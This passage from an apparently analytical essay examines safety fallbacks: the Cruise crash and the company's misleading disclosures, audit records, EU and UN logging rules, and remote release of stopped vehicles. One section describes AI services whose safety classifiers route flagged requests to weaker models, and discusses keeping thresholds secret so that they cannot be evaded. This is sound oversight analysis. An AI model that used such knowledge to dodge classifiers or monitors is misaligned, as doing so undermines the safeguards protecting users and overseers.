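| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The second movement was a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Cruise car's response to a collision depended partly on where its software located the impact. After a frontal impact with a person, the car was to make an emergency stop. After a side impact, it was to pull over into the outermost lane, which is sensible after a scrape because it clears the road. The software located the impact from the object's track just before contact. At that moment the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, bent towards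 the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car moved off at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's chief executive reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because the programme allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over. A different fallback ended the manoeuvre. It reacted to the wheel speeds and had no information about the pedestrian. Exponent describes that stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that it was gradual.

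Koopman and Exponent also disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent's summary suggests that it may not have been able to, while Koopman takes a calculation in the same analysis to mean that braking as soon as she landed would have prevented contact. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph at that moment, and braking hard, at 8 m/s², it would have needed about 4.2 metres to stop. She was 6.6 metres away, so the software had a little under 0.3 seconds to react. It took about half a second. Koopman is probably right that a very fast system could have avoided hitting her, but no human driver would have reacted in time.

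The dragging is easier to judge. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote staff had no chance to check, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over when they connected.

### What Cruise told people the next day

Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm found that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company met its regulators on 3 October. An engineering director had worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and posted this to colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that a company lawyer regarded the movement as the "Biggest issue candidly."

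Cruise planned to show the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, a 45-second video of the whole incident and then wait for questions. The engineering director played the video from his home computer over a poor connection, and it kept freezing. According to at least two participants, he paused it at one point after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later.

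The meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the cars, went much the same way. DMV officials say the footage they saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff who attended say they played the full video, and a search of the engineering director's computer did not resolve the disagreement. He and a colleague recalled that he had told the DMV the car went to a "minimal risk condition". The officials presumably knew this term for the fallback, but they could not have learned from it that someone was under the car at the time. Quinn Emanuel makes the same point.

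That afternoon, only the city's transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly, and they watched it several times. They noticed the dragging themselves and asked about it. The DMV says it eventually learned of the movement from another government agency.

Cruise's first two written reports also left out the dragging. NHTSA's rules call for a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who said he had not heard about the dragging drafted the report due within a day, and nobody discussed adding it. Cruise repeated that account in its ten-day report and stated that there were no updates. It included the dragging only in its 30-day report, after GM had urged it to.

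On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise was still falsely telling journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian, and showing them a clip that ended at the impact. Its communications team had drafted the statement before learning that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but senior members of the team knew by that afternoon that it was wrong. The head of communications wrote that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press. The dragging became public on 6 October, when Forbes reported it.

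A company can hardly justify waiting for questions when its audience cannot see what it should ask about. A better briefing from Cruise would have begun by saying that, after the first stop, the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath because the software had misjudged where the impact was. Cruise did not know the whole explanation that morning, but it knew that the car had pulled forward with the pedestrian underneath.

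### A review that the company paid for

Quinn Emanuel had access to all of Cruise's staff and documents. It examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, poor coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed them. Cruise accepted these conclusions in a statement on its website.

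The firm's clients were nonetheless Cruise and GM. It did not interview any regulators, so its account of the disputed DMV meeting relies mostly on the memories of Cruise staff and Cruise's own messages. Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its workforce during the review, and several people who had been at the scene or watched remotely did not give interviews. The legal scholar Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing from inside GM. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not confirm that the data were complete. Neither firm's review covered Cruise's wider safety practices, which is largely why Koopman wrote his own analysis.

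Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that conducted Cruise's review, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Later that year, Cruise was criminally charged with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve the charge. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the deferred prosecution agreement lasts three years. Prosecutors normally drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms of such an agreement. The two conclusions are partly compatible, because the law firm concentrated on the meetings and the charge concerned a written report. But a reader who relied only on the company's review would have judged Cruise too favorably.

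The other penalties were also modest for a company of this size. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million and required a corrective plan, quarterly meetings and regular reports on its operations for at least two years. According to the consent order, Cruise also had to amend four earlier crash reports. California's Public Utilities Commission approved a settlement of $112,500 in 2024, after Cruise first offered $75,000. All the penalties together come to about $2.1 million. The DMV had also suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise had recalled the software in 950 cars. Losing the right to carry passengers in San Francisco almost certainly cost Cruise more than the fines.

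### Reasons to hold details back

Few people would defend what Cruise told journalists. There are better arguments for keeping parts of an activation rule from the public.

One argument against publishing exact thresholds is commercial. A threshold such as 0.5 metres may come from years of testing, and a competitor who can read it benefits without doing that testing. If companies had to publish every such figure, some might test less or write less down.

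A company may have reason to keep a figure from competitors, but that does not justify keeping it from a regulator who can protect it. NHTSA asked Cruise for the crash video under the heading "CBI", the usual abbreviation for confidential business information. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code that they obtain under it. Companies also tend to claim secrecy for far more than their valuable figures. Smith found even the number of camera views blacked out in Exponent's analysis, and asks what Cruise could gain by hiding it. The same document describes a video made from nine camera views.

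Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold records that show people. The Cruise video showed a woman suffering terrible injuries, and employees recalled that this was partly why the chief executive wanted journalists to see only the Nissan's impact. But Cruise could have disclosed the dragging in a sentence, without publishing the footage. The delivery robot's records could reveal who gets regular deliveries from a pharmacy. The company can avoid this by publishing monthly totals for a district instead of the time and place of each stop. Winfield and colleagues raise a similar worry that the talking teddy bear's explanations might disclose things about the child who owns it.

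The security argument against publishing a fallback's trigger is that people may use the information to avoid the fallback or set it off on purpose. Winfield and colleagues accept that secrecy is often a first line of defence. Secrecy is a weak defence when people can discover the trigger by watching the system. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no technical documents. Secrecy is more useful when the trigger is hard to observe and the people trying to avoid it have a lot to gain.

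### When an AI service switches models

Some AI services have a fallback of this kind. When an automated classifier (software that sorts requests into categories) flags a request as possibly dangerous, a less capable model answers it instead of the one the user chose. The weaker model can do less harm if the request is dangerous, and a user whose request was wrongly flagged still gets an answer.

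Company documents show different approaches to telling users about fallback. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said in the announcement that its classifiers for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would sometimes interrupt harmless conversations. Users could then continue with Sonnet 4, an older model that posed less risk. Anthropic also said it had reduced these false activations tenfold since first describing the classifiers, but it did not give the rate. Under this approach, users know that the conversation has been interrupted and decide whether to accept the older model.

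In February 2026, OpenAI described an automatic switch between models in the documentation for Codex, its programming tool. The system monitored requests to the new GPT-5.3-Codex model for suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk ones to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic and wrote that it was still refining the classifiers and the notices to users. People doing legitimate security work could apply for trusted access.

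In September 2025, the same company had begun switching some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Users did not necessarily get a weaker model, but they still had to find out about the switch themselves. The head of ChatGPT said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Cruise had also waited for questions, and a user with no reason to suspect a switch is unlikely to ask.

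If a programmer asks for a check of her company's software and the weaker model finds no faults, she may trust the result more than she should. She needs to know that the system switched models, which model answered and how to appeal. She doesn't need the classifier's score or the exact threshold for switching, and publishing those would help the people the fallback is meant to stop. An immediate notice also gives those people some information, so a company might reasonably keep the notice general, but it should still tell users about the switch.

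### Does a partial disclosure work?

One compromise is to tell the public that a fallback exists, what it does and how often it starts, and to give the exact thresholds only to regulators and investigators.

Cruise had published some of the most important facts about its fallback. Its 2022 safety report listed five "degraded states", from a minor fault that lets the car finish its shift to a total loss of automated driving that makes it stop in its lane. Exponent's report reprints the list in full, though much of its section on collision detection is redacted. But the list covers malfunctions, and the car that dragged the pedestrian had none when it hit her. A firefighter could not have learned from the list that after some collisions the car would drive on by itself to find a better place to stop.

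One more line could have said so without giving any thresholds. Someone in the fire service might well have asked what would happen if a person was under the car. That isn't guaranteed, and Cruise's engineers had far more information and did not prevent the problem. But rescuers think about trapped people more than most software teams do.

Publishing how often a fallback starts is less informative than it sounds. Suppose the delivery robots cover 50,000 km in a month and stop 1,000 times, or 20 times per 1,000 km. The company then lengthens the persistence time by a second, and the rate falls to 8. This may be an improvement if most of the missing stops were false activations, but every justified stop now comes later too. The public cannot tell from the rate whether the change was good, though a regulator with the threshold and the records can. The company should therefore at least publish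 the date of every change to the rule next to the rate.

Rates also give almost no information about rare disasters. According to Quinn Emanuel, the October crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. A table of pullover manoeuvres up to September 2023 would have looked reassuring.

The compromise of disclosing what a fallback does but not its exact threshold leaves out the kind of signal that starts it. It would not have revealed the most alarming fact about MCAS, that it relied on a single sensor. Companies could usually disclose the kind of signal without helping anyone misuse the system. For example, "The robot stops when it is unsure of its position" gives away very little, but it lets outsiders ask how the robot detects that uncertainty.

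The compromise also depends on regulators examining what they receive. NHTSA discovered what Cruise's crash reports had left out by watching the video it had requested. An agency without the staff or expertise to do that would leave the thresholds unchecked, and nobody else could check them. Independent researchers could see them under a confidentiality agreement, and a company could publish old thresholds after replacing them.

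People affected by a particular activation need to be told when it happens, which published totals can't do. The programmer sees a line on the screen, and the pedestrian gets a light and a voice. The company should have to justify withholding each figure. It has a fair case for withholding an AI service's classifier score. It could probably publish the delivery robot's 0.5-metre figure on its website, since people can already stop the robot by standing in front of it.

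## What records an audit needs and who should hold them

The company states on its website that the delivery robot stops at a position error of 0.5 metres. To check what the robot did on a particular afternoon, an auditor needs a record made at the time. She can use that record to audit the event, by asking whether the robot acted as the approved rule required. She can also audit the rule, by asking whether the company should keep it.

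The same stop can look good in one audit and bad in the other. Suppose a robot beside a glass-fronted building stops after exactly 2 seconds above the threshold, although it was within 10 centimetres of its computed position all along. The event passes its audit because the robot followed the rule, but it counts against the rule as a false activation. Now suppose a software error stops another robot after 1 second instead of 2, just short of an open manhole. The stop was fortunate, but the event fails its audit because the robot didn't follow the rule, and the company needs to find the bug.

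Auditing a single event requires one very detailed record. To audit the rule that triggers fallback, an auditor needs many records, the number of hours in which nothing happened, and a way to find the stops that should have happened but didn't.

### An event record for the delivery robot

This invented record describes one stop, with a column for what would be lost if each field were missing.

| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
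|---|---|---|
| Time | 16:42:07.0, from a clock checked against satellite time | Whether the robot stopped before or after a cyclist braked on a street camera's recording |
| Software and rule version | Software 8.3, rule 12 (0.5 m, 2 s) | Which rule the company had approved for that robot on that day |
| Trigger values | Ten readings a second from 30 s before to 90 s after; above 0.5 m from 16:42:05.0 | Whether the error stayed above the threshold for the full 2 seconds |
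| Blocking condition | Not on a crossing, according to both map and kerb sensor | Whether the robot should have delayed the stop |
| Fallback state | Brakes commanded at 16:42:07.0, wheels still at 16:42:08.0, lights on, message sent | Whether the robot really stopped or only issued the command |
| Operator's inputs | Supervisor 4 opened the camera view at 16:42:31 | Whether she looked before she acted |
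| Override | Stop cancelled at 16:42:48, robot steered 2 m by camera until 16:43:02 | Whether a person or the software moved the robot |
| Exit | Error below 0.3 m from 16:43:20, supervisor confirmed at 16:43:33 | Whether the robot resumed its trip before the rule allowed |

This event passes because the error stayed high for 2 seconds, nothing blocked the stop, and the robot resumed only after more than 10 seconds of good readings and a confirmation.

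A blank override field could mean that the supervisor pressed nothing or that the button was broken. The robot should therefore record "no input, button working" when that is the case.

The version matters because companies often update a fleet gradually, so two robots on the same street may follow different rules. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the EU AI Act, counts logs that aren't linked to a version of the AI system as a separate gap.

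None of these fields shows whether the danger was real, because the position error is the robot's own estimate. The auditor needs independent evidence to check this, such as camera images she can match to a street map. The recorder also has to keep working during the fault it records. A pacemaker that has lost its radio link cannot report to the clinic, and a robot whose main computer writes the log will record nothing once that computer freezes.

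### How existing recorders compare

| Scheme | What it keeps | For how long | Main gap when auditing a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Speeds, control positions, autopilot modes and much else, continuously | Last 25 hours | Often lacks what the pilots' displays showed |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, alarms and other sounds | Last 2 hours, or 25 on newer airliners | Lacks anything the crew did or thought in silence |
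| Car crash recorder | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | Until someone reads it or a later event replaces it | Lacks fallbacks that end without a serious crash |
| Driving data store under UN Regulation No. 157 | Time-stamped entries for takeover requests, fallbacks and failures | About six months of use | Lacks the readings that led to the fallback |
| Ethical black box (a proposal) | Sensor readings, actions and decisions | Up to the designer | No general legal duty to fit one |
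| Logs under the EU AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | No list of fields for most systems |

Aviation has the most experience with such records. Search teams recovered the recorders of Air France flight 447 from the seabed in May 2011, almost two years after the crash. Without the recorders, investigators might never have learned that the co-pilot pulled the nose up. But the data recorder had not stored the readings on his display, so the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, could not establish exactly what he saw. It recommended that airliners also carry a camera that records the instrument panel.

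Records can also be lost simply because nobody stops them from being overwritten. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time after the landing, so its two-hour loop recorded over the event. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour recorders, with a 2030 deadline for airliners already in service.

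Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights, looking for patterns such as approaches that are too fast. European rules require this for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, while the American programme is voluntary. This routine monitoring is closer to an audit of the rule, whereas a crash recorder mainly helps audit the event.

### Crash recorders and the driving data store

Car crash recorders, or event data recorders, have their own UN regulation, No. 160. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they record data for crash investigations and for analysing how safety equipment performed. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of their technical advice to the British government, explain that these recorders typically store data only if a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. A car may therefore hit a pedestrian or cyclist without the recorder storing any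 data.

How often the recorder takes a reading also matters. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 a UN working group chose ten readings a second, rather than two, for the next version of the crash-recorder rules. Regulators had argued that investigators needed the higher rate, while industry had objected to the burden. At 130 km/h, a car travels 18 m between readings at the lower rate and 3.6 m at the higher one. Even ten readings a second can miss a stop as short as the Cruise car's, which lasted a twentieth of a second.

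For automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157 instead requires a data storage system for automated driving. It records when automated driving starts or ends, when the car issues a takeover request, and when the car begins an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. It also records detected collisions, severe failures, and cases where the car weakens or suppresses the driver's input. Each entry has a date and time, and some have a reason. A footnote in the regulation equates six months of use with 2,500 time stamps, about 14 a day.

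The fields make sense if the main question is who was driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* describes the concept as a record of driver-system interactions around a critical event, with particular attention to liability. Such a record is less useful for checking an activation rule. It might show that an unplanned event led the car to issue a takeover request, but it need not contain the camera or radar readings behind that decision.

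The record also can't always show whether the car waited long enough between the request and the manoeuvre, because the time stamps are in whole seconds. If the request is at 14:03:22 and the manoeuvre at 14:03:32, the real interval could be between about 9 and 11 seconds. The regulation normally requires at least 10, so an auditor could not tell from these entries whether the car had complied.

*Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineers' association SAE, gives a reason to record more. Without a human driver, the driving system's data could be the only account of a collision. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends recording 39 data elements to show what the system "saw" and "did".

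### The ethical black box

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out what a robot had done and why it had caused an accident. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues later drafted an open standard for such a recorder in social robots (*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, 2022).

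"Ethical" refers mainly to accountability, and the box does not evaluate whether a decision was right. Recording a reason is hard when a large neural network made the decision, because the network produces numbers that may not correspond to any reason a person could understand. Recording why a fallback started is much easier. The delivery robot's rule, for example, has few inputs, and the readings that crossed the threshold are the reason.

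### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. The article sets a detailed minimum list of what to record only for remote biometric identification, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Driouich and colleagues treat a system ID, time stamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags as mandatory fields. These are sensible, but Article 12 does not list them for high-risk systems in general.

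Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. If a supermarket chain runs robots whose manufacturer stores the data, the chain may have no logs to keep. Their contract should therefore specify who keeps which logs before an accident happens.

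Six months is short for either kind of audit. An auditor comparing this winter's stops with last winter's needs more than a year of logs, and someone hurt by a robot in England normally has three years to sue. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so in the second year an auditor might have the approved rule but no record of how the system had applied it. German road traffic law has a better arrangement for automated cars, with six months for ordinary data and three years after an accident.

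### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The UN's vehicle-rules forum voted for the broader UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, on 24 June 2026, but a legal step remains. Under United Nations (2026), a formal notification to the countries concerned dated 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026), there are 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to block it. The June vote was unanimous among the parties that took part, which makes entry into force at the end of January 2027 very likely. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) expected it about a month after the vote was announced, but the six-month objection period rules that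 out.

The forum adopted the same rules under a second agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Each country in that agreement decides how to put the rules into its national law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations.

Manufacturers must run a safety management system, the organisation and procedures that control risk from development until the vehicles are in use. Sidley reports that the draft requires periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Once the vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report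 these to the authorities. In *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, a Japanese official explains that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Good records therefore matter more than they would under a fixed test, because much of the evidence is gathered after approval.

The regulation also requires a driving data store that records more than the one under No. 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's guidance covers time-stamped entries for fallback responses and for leaving the conditions the system was designed for, as well as detailed readings around triggering events such as collisions. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction to the draft, records the group's agreement that camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it should be mandatory. If a car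 waits 10 seconds between a takeover request and a minimal risk manoeuvre and then hits something, those images could miss the problem that prompted the request.

Audits of fallbacks are affected by whether a fallback without a collision also triggers detailed recording. If the store keeps only a time-stamped entry for such a fallback, an auditor will learn that the car stopped but will find it hard to judge whether it should have. Chen and Hynd, who wrote before the text was final, included system-initiated fallbacks among their triggering events.

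UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that the data must be easy to retrieve through a publicly standardised interface, whether the manufacturer stores them in the car or elsewhere. Sidley's account of the draft also mentions protection against manipulation, standard formats, and explanatory information from the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, as of February 2026, the working group had not decided whether recorders should have fire-resistant storage, as airliners' recorders have had for decades.

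### Why activation logs hide missed activations

A log of activations records every stop, justified or false, but not the cases where the system should have stopped and didn't. Let *J* be the number of justified activations in a month, *F* the number of false ones and *M* the number of missed ones. An auditor who examines every stop can calculate the share that were justified, *J*/(*J* + *F*), but not the share of dangers that the rule caught, *J*/(*J* + *M*), because the log doesn't include missed activations. If *J* is 50, the rule caught all the dangers when *M* is 0 and half of them when *M* is 50, but the log would be the same in both cases.

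Replay is one way to find *M*. The auditor runs stored sensor data from ordinary trips through the rule. She works out where the robot really was, using a better map and readings from later in the trip, and looks for periods when the true error was above 0.5 metres for 2 seconds and the robot kept going. The same data can test a proposed 3-second rule before the company adopts it. Replay becomes less reliable after the point where the new rule would have acted differently, because people on the pavement would have reacted to a stopped robot.

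The company has to store records of ordinary trips so that an auditor can look for missed activations. If its fleet runs 30,000 hours a month and it keeps a random 1% of them, the auditor gets 300 hours a month. With one missed activation per 1,000 hours, she would find one about every three months on average, while the fleet would have around 90 in that time.

A better sample includes near misses. To capture them, the recorder needs its own trigger, preferably one that uses a different sensor from the fallback, because a trigger based on the same position estimate would miss the same dangers. For example, the recorder could save the last minute of data whenever the robot's bumper touches something or the supervisor grabs the controls.

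Carmakers and regulators have not agreed on such a trigger for cars. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission proposal from November 2025 to use time-to-collision. The UN working group has left near misses to a second phase, and in March 2026 it still wanted to clarify what the term covers and how recording them would improve safety. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the associations of carmakers and European parts suppliers, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that lorries and buses must store for months. That concern is reasonable because ordinary hard braking could fill the memory. But without a workable trigger, a car that should have started a fallback and avoided a crash only by luck may leave no detailed record.

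Fault injection avoids the problem by creating the danger on purpose. On a closed course, engineers could shift the robot's satellite position by a centimetre a second, or freeze the program that estimates the error so that it keeps reporting 0.1 metres. They know when the robot should stop, so they can count the times it doesn't. The method covers only faults that somebody thought of, and it doesn't measure how often those faults occur on a real street.

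### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a company reports no false activations in 3,000 hours. If they occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

For 3,000 hours without a false activation, the bound is about one false activation per 1,000 hours. A hundred robots working ten hours a day would complete the 3,000 hours in three days. If their true rate were at the bound, they would average one false activation a day, and the clean record would have been luck.

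The same 3,000 hours provide much weaker evidence about missed activations, because those can occur only when a danger requires the robot to stop. If the robot loses its position once in 1,000 hours, the record contains about three such losses. If it stopped for all three, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is still 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. If it stopped for all of 300 injected faults, the bound would fall to about 1%, but only for faults like those.

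To show a false-activation rate below one in 100,000 hours, the fleet would need 300,000 hours without a false activation, which would take 300 days. If the company changes the rule after 100 days, the count strictly has to start again. Engineers can argue that some earlier hours still count. They would be right about a new paint colour, but a new camera changes the readings the trigger depends on. Engineers can make this case only if the records state which version was running. Several companies could also combine their hours if they used the same record format and similar enough rules.

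### Who should hold the records

Manufacturers generally want to keep the records themselves. They designed the software and know what its readings mean. An outsider may mistake a reported position error of 0.8 metres for the robot's true error. A company that holds its own data can also find and correct a fault within days, without asking an agency for access.

They also object to the cost of storage. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026) warns that excessive data requirements could raise cloud storage costs and make vehicles needlessly complicated. Cost is a fair argument against keeping all the video, but a poor one against keeping the trigger values. If the delivery robot stores 20 values of 4 bytes each, ten times a second for the two minutes in its event record, one stop takes 96 kilobytes and 1,000 stops take 96 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Two minutes of video at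 1 megabyte a second takes 120 megabytes, or 120 gigabytes for 1,000 stops.

Privacy gives manufacturers a stronger case against wide access. The video shows passers-by, and the operator's inputs show how quickly each supervisor works. An employer could use those records to discipline supervisors, who might then avoid using the override. Airlines faced a similar problem with routine flight data, and many have agreements with pilots' unions that restrict who can identify a crew. The UN guidance also allows restrictions on access to time stamps for data protection. These are reasons to limit who can see the records, but the manufacturer is not necessarily the safest holder.

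Critics answer that a company should not have sole control of evidence that could be used against it. Cruise's regulators learned from a video what the company's first reports had left out. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from a car that was on Autopilot in a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. An expert working for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the crash recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately, and a jury found the company partly liable for the crash. Because even an honest company can lose data, critics want an outside party to have a right of access.

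They also want tamper-evident storage, in which any later change leaves a visible trace. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one digit of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. The robot combines each record *r* with the previous fingerprint:

*h*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>n</sub>, *h*<sub>n−1</sub>)

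If someone alters record 40, fingerprint 40 no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. A company with the whole chain could recalculate all of them to hide the change, so the robot has to send its latest fingerprint to an outsider, say once a day. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes, so 100 robots would send 3.2 kilobytes a day. The outsider would learn practically nothing about the people in the video.

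A hash chain cannot show that a record was true when the robot wrote it, or restore one that the company has deleted. It also does not determine who may read the records. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, an authority can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, which gives companies a good reason to keep their records.

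In a workable arrangement, the manufacturer could keep the full data and the regulator could keep the daily fingerprints. After a serious event, an independent body would get a complete copy within a day or so, before the robot's memory fills up. The manufacturer would still explain the data but could no longer choose which parts others see.

### Independent investigation and company reporting

Under the international rules for aviation accident investigation, a state authority takes charge of the flight recorders, and the manufacturer's engineers help interpret them without taking custody. The investigation's stated purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts decide blame. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors with a similar purpose for self-driving vehicles.

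Such investigations are slow, and an agency can carry out only a few. The BEA published its final report on flight 447 three years after the crash, and robots with a dangerous rule could make thousands of trips in that time.

Company reporting is faster and covers far more events. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes the current American rules for automated cars, which give a company five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less severe crashes with property damage go into monthly reports if they meet certain criteria, including expected damage above $1,000.

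NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours. Including the rules for driver-assistance systems, it expects about 110 companies to submit 9,574 responses a year and spend 19,208 hours on them. That averages roughly 175 hours per company, or about a month's work for one person, which is a modest burden for a carmaker but a larger one for a small start-up.

These reports contain only enough basic information for NHTSA to decide which crashes to follow up, and they leave out most of what an audit of a fallback needs. A car that stops without cause in a fast lane appears in them only if there is a crash. Even then, a report is required only if the system was active at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so none is required when a driver crashes 40 seconds after taking over.

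NHTSA has also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but outsiders can no longer tell whether a company that filed nothing had no crashes or forgot to report. The agency could solve this with a one-line form for months without crashes.

The two approaches work best together, because an independent investigator can use company reports to decide where to look. A city that licenses delivery robots could require both in the permit. The company would report its hours and stops every month, and hand over the full record within a day if someone was hurt. An outside engineer would also examine ten stops and ten uneventful hours each month, which the city would choose at random.

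## Who may end a fallback and who may change its rule

A single bad reading can start a fallback, but ending one safely takes more information. The cause may still be present, and the person deciding may be in another city, relying on the cameras of the vehicle that has just failed. A mistaken release can also do more harm than an unnecessary stop. A delivery robot that stops without need blocks the pavement for a while, but if its supervisor releases it while it is still lost, it may drive into someone. The Cruise car, for example, drove on before anyone had checked what was under it.

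Someone needs the authority to end a particular fallback. Someone, possibly a different person, also needs the authority to change the rule when the stops it triggers keep turning out badly.

### From a minimal risk condition back to traffic

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that most research on minimal risk manoeuvres ends when the vehicle stops. They consider what should happen next to a privately owned automated car. Its remote operator has to:

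1. notice the stopped car and work out what is happening inside and around it
2. find out why it stopped and whether the cause has gone
3. decide whether it should stay, rejoin the traffic or "limp" to a safer place
4. check the manoeuvre that the car proposes, or suggest another
5. watch the car as it rejoins the traffic, then hand control back to the automated driving system.

Finding the cause is hard because the operator gets most of her information from the car. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a stop, from flash ice to passengers interfering with the controls. If heavy rain caused the stop, she can see when the rain ends. If one of two power supplies failed, the car may drive normally on the other, but it has no backup.

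Whether to move the car depends heavily on where it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that each minute in a motorway lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious collision, and that a recovery truck needs 40 minutes to arrive. Waiting carries a risk of about 4 in 1,000. If driving to the hard shoulder carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the operator should move the car, even with a fault. If the car is already on the hard shoulder, and the risk per minute there is 100 times lower, waiting carries a risk of about 4 in 100,000. Moving the car at the same 1 in 1,000 risk would then be 25 times more dangerous than waiting.

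Sometimes both options are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself at all where its fallback would leave it in that situation. They developed their scenarios in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so the paper is better evidence of what an operator may face than of how often she would make the wrong decision.

### What EU, German and Swiss rules require

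The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. As Kröger and Brettin quote it, a vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an on-board or remote operator, or both have confirmed that the cause "is no longer present". According to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, the regulation does not allow the remote operator to drive the vehicle.

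Read literally, this exit rule would keep a car with a lasting fault in a motorway lane even if it could reach the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin found no provision for a cause that persists, or for a car that has lost only some of its abilities. The regulation leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. The international standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter in that it always requires a person to take part before the vehicle resumes its trip.

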